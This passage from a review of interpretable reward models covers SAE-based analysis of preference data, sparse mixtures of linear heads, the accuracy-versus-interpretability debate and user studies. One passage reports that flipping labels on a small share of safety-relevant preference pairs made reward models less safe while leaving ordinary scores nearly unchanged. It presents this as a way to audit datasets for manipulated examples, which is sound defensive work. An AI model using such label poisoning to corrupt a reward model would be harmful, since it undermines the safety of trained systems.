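An SAE can also be useful if it plays no part in computing the reward. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained ordinary reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs related to safety, and then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on their activations. For each latent, they added up its strength over all the preferred answers (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed:

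s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all latents, keeps rare latents from getting extreme scores. If C is 20, a latent with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.33. A latent with totals of 1 and 0 scores 0.05, but would score 1 without C. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to choose SARM's safety latent.

GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranking latents were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating. The ratings seem reasonable, since GPT-4o and human raters agreed exactly on over 80% of 500 randomly chosen latents and never differed by more than two points out of five. But a label can leave a latent's role unclear. GPT-4o described the top-ranked latent as responding to content that engages in or promotes harm, yet its score is +0.59, which by the formula means that it was more active on the preferred answers. Perhaps the researchers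 left out a minus sign, or perhaps the latent responds to harmful subjects in general, which a refusal may also mention.

The researchers used the 32 latents to rank the preference pairs by how clearly the preferred answer was safer. Reversing the labels of a small share of the highest-ranking pairs made newly trained reward models much less safe but barely changed their scores on ordinary conversation. Removing some of the lowest-ranking pairs made the reward models safer. The latents evidently help find pairs that matter for safety, so they are useful for checking a dataset for mislabelled or manipulated examples.

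This is weaker evidence about how the reward model reaches its scores, because SAFER ranks latents by how they differ between preferred and rejected answers, not by how much they affect the reward. As with an accurate probe, a latent may detect something the rest of the network doesn't use. Shi and colleagues took activations from three quarters of the way through the network, so the remaining layers could use, combine or discard any of these latents.

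*What's in My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF), by Movva and colleagues, applies sparse features to the preference data alone. It trains an SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in a pair. Its 32 features describe contrasts, such as one answer being blunter than the other, and are few enough for a person to read them all. In tests by Wang and colleagues, removing one feature changed the preferred answer in 7% to 9% of the pairs for which it mattered most, far more than for SARM. WIMHF predicted preferences slightly more accurately than SARM on comparisons from Reddit (65% against 63%) but much less accurately on a large mixed dataset (60% against 76%). For such varied data, it seems better suited to showing what people preferred than to serving as a reward model.

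### Sparse mixtures of linear heads

All these methods make the features sparse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the raw activations and makes the choice of linear head sparse instead. Wang and colleagues froze a trained reward model with 3 billion parameters and attached several linear heads to its activations. A small neural network, the router, weights the heads based on the prompt, much like ArmoRM's gate. These heads learn from preference pairs alone, whereas ArmoRM's learned from ratings on named attributes, and without further constraints they end up almost interchangeable. To prevent this, the researchers added three penalties to the loss. One makes the router rely on few heads for each prompt, another makes it use all the heads about equally across prompts, and the last makes the heads differ in which answers they score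 higher.

They first tested this on Reddit questions from 16 forums, which they grouped into academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model had five heads and was trained without the group labels. For each head, they looked at the 50 prompts where the router gave it the most weight. With the penalties, 85% of these prompts came from the head's main group, compared with 61% without. A question about crushing garlic before cooking, for example, gave the cooking head a weight of 0.88. Accuracy with the penalties was 70.2%, compared with 72.9% without them and 70.7% for a single linear head.

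The heads also differed in skill. In one run, the cooking head chose the better answer to cooking questions 68% of the time, while the other four scored between 50% and 62%. This doesn't prove that the cooking head is unusually good, because the penalties push the heads apart and may have made the others worse at cooking.

The researchers then trained 20 heads on a large mixed dataset and compared them with the SAE-based reward models. The last column gives each component's accuracy on the examples where it is most active, minus the average accuracy of all components on those examples.

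| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of descriptions with activity | Specialisation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear head | 83.5% | – | – |
| 20 heads without the penalties | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| 20 heads with the penalties | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.1 |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 | −9.1 |

The mixture had an advantage because its heads used the activations of a strong reward model that other researchers had already trained. SARM started from a general language model and learned its preferences from 36,000 pairs. The accuracy gap is therefore not a clean measure of how much an SAE reduces accuracy. The correlations are not quite comparable either, since a head's description only has to identify a kind of prompt, which is usually easier than describing a quality of an answer.

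The main weakness of the descriptions is that one such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" identifies which prompts a head handles but not what it rewards in a solution. The head's individual weights are also as meaningless as those of any other probe on raw activations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, and their follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights*, describes each head by the pairs of answers to which it contributes most. One of the new descriptions, "correction of false premises rather than accepting them", does name a preference. But three of the 20 heads received the same description, exact adherence to output-format constraints. The follow-up also found that the original penalties don't always produce specialists. With 20 heads on Reddit data, a head's average advantage on its own prompts was only 0.07 points.

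#### Adapting the reward to other preferences

Wang and colleagues argue that separate heads are useful as well as readable, because developers can adapt the reward to new preferences by changing only the router. They tested this on pairs of answers where the better one depends on which quality someone cares about, such as humour or scientific rigour. They adapted the models to each of seven qualities with 50 examples. The sparse mixture's accuracy rose from 46% to 72%, SARM's from 49% to 64%, and the unpenalised mixture's from 44% to 53%. SARM did slightly better on humour, but its score on factual accuracy fell from 72% to 57%, while the sparse mixture's rose from 79% to 84%.

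The changes in the router are only partly understandable. To favour factual accuracy, the router understandably gave more weight to a head that handles summaries and information extraction. To favour innovativeness, it selected a head that handles questions with factual errors or absurd premises. The researchers consider such associations plausible, but few people would have predicted the one for innovativeness from the descriptions.

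They also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on the adapted rewards, something Zhang and colleagues did not try with SARM. Another language model compared the small model's answers to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the unadapted reward. The model with the adapted reward won 106 comparisons and lost 91 on creativity, and won 104 and lost 89 on scientific rigour. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

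## How much accuracy does an inspectable model give up, and do people gain from it?

Readable reward models have beaten conventional ones in some tests and done much worse in others. Classifiers on SAE latents rarely beat probes on raw activations. Researchers in medicine, lending and criminal justice have debated for longer whether a readable model has to be less accurate. Their data often comes in tables, whose columns have a meaning before anyone trains a model.

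### Tables with meaningful columns

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features. If such data is well prepared, she writes, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

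Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, found a model that does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
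- anyone with more than three prior offences

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against complex machine learning than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret score was no better than three public rules. The other research she cites is more relevant, because it found that standard and interpretable machine learning were about equally accurate at predicting many types of crime.

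Another of her examples is a linear model with whole-number weights, which predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, one for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or older. Two more terms are worth a point each. The published risks match the logistic function with a constant of −1:

risk = σ(points − 1)

One point therefore means a risk of 50%, and two points mean 73%. A judge could work this out on paper.

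Short models also give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with three has a 3% chance. Tests on clean data would not show this disadvantage of the longer form.

Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can improve its data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements. The most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

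### Many models that fit equally well

Why would a simple model so often be good enough? Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, suggest that many datasets have a large number of good models, so that a simple one is likely to be among them. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is close to the lowest possible:

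Rashomon set = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + θ}

F is the collection of models being considered, and θ is the extra loss someone will accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the Rashomon set.

Suppose F contains 10,000 models, the best of which misclassifies 20% of the training examples, and θ is one percentage point. The set then contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%. If there are 500 of them, the ratio is 5%. Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 models are simple enough to read. If these were a random sample of the 10,000, the chance that none of them was in the set would be about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the set contained only ten models, that chance would be about 90%.

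However, simple models are not a random sample, and they could all perform badly on a task that requires complexity. Semenova and colleagues therefore have to assume that simple models can closely approximate complex ones in order to prove that the set contains a simple model. They also treat similar accuracy across very different learning algorithms as a sign that the set is large. Developers can check for this easily before starting the harder search for a readable model.

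Semenova and colleagues tested decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public datasets. In all 52, allowing larger models at first reduced the error, while the Rashomon ratio rose or stayed about the same. The error then levelled off and the ratio fell. The turning point was often a good choice of model size, since larger models added little accuracy.

Noise seems to be one reason the sets are large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data leads to larger Rashomon ratios because of how people usually train models. This fits the crime data, since whether someone is arrested depends on many things that court records don't contain. Human preferences between two answers are noisy too, which might favour simple reward models, but only if their features capture what people care about.

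A large Rashomon set also makes a readable model less informative about the world. If one good model relies on age and another on prior arrests, either model's weights show how that model works, but not which feature matters more. This resembles the problem with word count and sentence count, except that here the alternatives may be different kinds of model.

### How well the claim holds up on tables

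Rudin co-wrote both of these papers, so independent comparisons are useful. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early one by David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the task.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found no consistent winner between neural networks and additive models, which give each feature its own curve. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more features, although this advantage narrowed over time. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models and two classical methods with five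 black-box models on 20 datasets, and concluded that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes. An additive model also slightly outperformed a random forest on the pneumonia data.

A linear model can be less accurate than other readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, the best performers were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, and a type of additive model. For yes-or-no labels, the ranking was not stable, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

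Some results go against Rudin's claim. *XNNTab* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tabular data interpretable, reports higher accuracy than standard interpretable models on nearly all its datasets. On one dataset it only matched logistic regression, and on another it was slightly worse than two black-box methods. But the network's readability depends on the names given to its latents, which raises the problems described earlier.

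### Text, images and sound

The argument for simple models is weaker when the input is text, images or sound, because the raw numbers have little meaning and someone has to design the features. A feature map can also discard information that no later step can recover. Word counts are the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so no model that uses only the counts can determine who was bitten.

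This matters more for some tasks than others. In *Comparison of Feature- and Embedding-based Approaches for Audio and Visual Emotion Classification*, Trojer, Anžur and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise acted emotions from faces and, in a separate dataset, from voices. Their face features measured movements of named parts, such as the corners of the mouth, and their voice features included loudness and other standard properties of sound. They tested each classifier on people who were not in its training data.

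| Input | Engineered features | Best embedding | Both | Always the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 62% | 93% | 93% | 25% |
| Voices | 46% | 47% | 52% | 17% |

The engineered features were much less accurate than the embeddings on faces, but almost as accurate on voices. People who judged the same actors by voice alone recognised only 41% of the intended emotions, so the recordings may not have contained much more information for an embedding to capture. Combining the two kinds of feature gave 52%, which suggests that each still captured something the other missed.

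Learned features do not always beat engineered ones. The best face embedding came from a network trained to recognise emotions, while the embedding from a network trained to recognise people reached only 45%, well below the engineered features. Trojer and colleagues compressed each embedding to ten numbers, so the comparison may understate how well embeddings can perform. The best classifier on the engineered features was a random forest in both cases, so its predictions did not split into one contribution per feature, even though the features had names.

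Recent results on text are harder to interpret. To look for signs that people who review AI-written code become less attentive, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tries to tell later stretches of a reviewer's work from earlier ones. Always answering "late" would give an F1 score of 0.71. A small neural network on three numbers computed from sentence embeddings did only slightly better, at 0.74, and adding ten hand-coded features lowered the score to 0.67. Logistic regression on the hand-coded features alone scored 0.485.

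Those three numbers are partly readable. One measures how similar a reviewer's later comments are to the first ones, which a person can understand without knowing what any coordinate of the embedding represents. Developers can therefore sometimes build a named feature from unnamed ones, although nobody can say exactly which changes in wording lower the similarity.

*LinguaSynth* (2025) argues that simple classifiers with well-designed features can compete with deep learning. Its classifier sorts news articles with 84.9% accuracy, 3.3 points higher than a model based on weighted word counts. However, its features include learned embeddings as well as parts of speech and named entities, so its claim to be fully interpretable is doubtful. Beating word counts is also weak evidence of how it would compare with a large language model.

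Using a language model to score written criteria reduces this loss, because the model can tell who did what to whom. On conversations, Go and colleagues' criteria, scored this way, outperformed a standard reward model built on the same network. How much accuracy is lost by using named features therefore depends partly on who or what computes them, and older comparisons that used hand-coded features may overstate the loss.

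### Accuracy against the number of features

A developer doesn't have to choose between a fully readable model and an unreadable one. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features and replaced only its last linear layer. They fitted the new layer with the elastic net, which adds this penalty to the loss:

λ × [(1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights)]

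The first part is the L2 penalty and the second is the L1 penalty. A very large λ sets every weight to zero. As λ shrinks, features enter the model a few at a time, so fitting the model at a series of λ values shows how accuracy changes with the number of features.

For ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, three points on this curve are:

| Features used per class | Accuracy |
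|---|---|
| 2,048 (the original layer) | 74.0% |
| About 20 to 30 (the sparse layer) | 72.2% |
| The 10 with the largest weights in the sparse layer | 69.8% |

Accuracy fell very slowly at first and faster at the end as the researchers removed features. Removing about 99% of the features lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Going from there to ten features lowered it by another 2.5 points, though a layer trained with exactly ten might do better, because the researchers only deleted weights.

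On other tasks, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.4% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and from 83.3% to 77.4% for classifying photographs of ten kinds of place, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for detecting insults. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer within 5% of the best validation accuracy, so a developer who needed more accuracy could have kept more features.

They also showed that reading only the largest weights of an ordinary layer can mislead. With only their five largest weights, the original film-review classifier was right 53% of the time, close to guessing, while the sparse one kept its full accuracy of 90.4%. This supports Lipton's early warning that naming the largest contributions can misdescribe a model whose evidence is spread across many small ones.

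Even so, 20 to 30 features for each of a thousand classes means at least 20,000 weights, more than anyone would read. A person can inspect one class at a time, but the features still have no names. Wong and colleagues had to work out what each feature meant from word clouds and from images that strongly activate it.

The shape of such a curve depends on what people have to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts a label from similar training examples, so a person can check a prediction by looking at the examples that influenced it. Accuracy averaged about 70% across 55 datasets when all examples counted equally. It was close to a neural-network head's accuracy when the effective share of examples was between 20% and 60%. Using fewer examples made predictions easier to inspect but eventually less accurate. In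 a table with 10,000 rows, even a 10% share would leave about a thousand examples to read.

### Labour and computation

A readable model can match a black box in accuracy but take more work to build, because someone who knows the subject has to define the features. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) starts with 38 explicitly defined linguistic features from earlier research and drops eight of them. Gaebler and colleagues needed 329 items to cover a constitution, although a language model wrote most of the text.

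Developers can share the work of designing features with people who know nothing about machine learning. The MIT lecture notes describe Flock, a system that shows people two examples, such as a painting by Monet and one by Sisley, and asks which is which and why. It groups similar reasons, and people then turn each group into a question, such as "Does the painting have flowers in it?" Models that used the answers as features did better than models using raw data or machine-generated features. The questions are easy to understand because they come from reasons people gave in their own words, but the method only works for differences that people can notice and describe.

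Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build, but argues that for high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth an analyst's time. For a reward model, developers must also repeat this effort whenever they want to reward a behaviour that no existing item measures.

Computation is a separate cost. An algorithm such as CORELS looks for the model that minimises:

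share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists, though CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train, and it calls this extra time an "interpretability tax".

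Better algorithms can fit sparse final layers faster. On 50,000 images with 2,048 features each, a standard program took nearly 13 hours to fit a full series of sparse layers, while Wong and colleagues' program took 33 minutes on a graphics card. The ImageNet layers took about six hours. Training a large network takes much more computation than this, so computing time is rarely a good reason to avoid a sparse final layer.

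Named features can be faster or slower to compute than embeddings. Trojer and colleagues' voice features took 19 milliseconds per recording, against at least 99 for the embeddings, but their face features took 10 milliseconds and the best embedding only 2. Rubric items can require far more computation if a language model has to score each one separately.

### Do visible weights help people make decisions?

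Giving up accuracy for a readable model is only worthwhile if people can do something useful with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The model also used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

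For each apartment, the participants:

1. guessed what the model would predict
2. saw the prediction
3. gave their own estimate of the price

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better on average by accepting its answer.

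The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom, or more than a million dollars for all three. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who could not see any weights, even though they had the information they needed to spot the problem. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

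Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they learned about the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that some apartments had unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared, which fits their explanation.

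Showing more weights also seemed to make people worse at guessing the model's predictions. In an unplanned later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worse than every other group, including those who saw no weights. If eight contributions are too many for laypeople, the 192 behind a single SARM reward are unlikely to help them without a good summary. Experts might cope better, but the experiments didn't include any.

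### Do readable models help people find faults?

The evidence that inspectable models help people is more encouraging for developers. They usually want to know what is wrong with a model in general, whereas someone estimating a price needs to know whether one prediction is right.

Wong and colleagues first tested whether people can tell what a layer responds to. They showed online workers pictures of five features that a layer used for one class, together with their weights but not the name of the class. The workers then chose which of three photographs the model would consider the best match. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original one, while guessing would give 33%. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because five features make up a much larger share of a sparse layer, but having fewer features to read is also the practical advantage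 of a sparse layer.

The sparse layers also exposed a fault in a classifier for toxic comments. Other researchers had trained it to stop treating words about religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity, but in the sparse version these words had become strong evidence against toxicity. When Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic sentences, the sparse version changed its answer to "not toxic" for 74% of them. The standard version did so for 62% of the same sentences, so the original classifier had the weakness too.

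For more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Workers who saw a picture of the responsible feature said it matched the misclassified photograph in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. People could therefore recognise the cause of most of these errors, such as a pattern in the background, and developers could collect training images without it.

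There is much less evidence about SAE explanations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for studying a news classifier through a dictionary of 6,144 latents. That is too many to look through, so the user chooses an error, such as labelling a science article as business, and the tool ranks the latents by how often the classifier makes that error on texts that activate them.

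Five PhD students who worked on interpretability used the tool for 30 minutes and were then interviewed. They found the rankings helpful, but some thought the latents were hard to interpret or behaved unpredictably on new text. Several wanted to see the whole article because they couldn't tell from a short passage whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Most also wanted to see every latent active on a text, which someone would need to understand a single prediction. Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether the students found more faults, or found them faster, than they would have with another method.

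For rubric-based rewards, the best evidence still comes from developers working on their own models, as when Gaebler and colleagues corrected the weight on sycophancy. These developers knew the items well and were looking for problems. A stronger test would plant known faults in several reward models, give some developers the weights and others only sample scores, and count the faults each group finds and the false alarms it raises.
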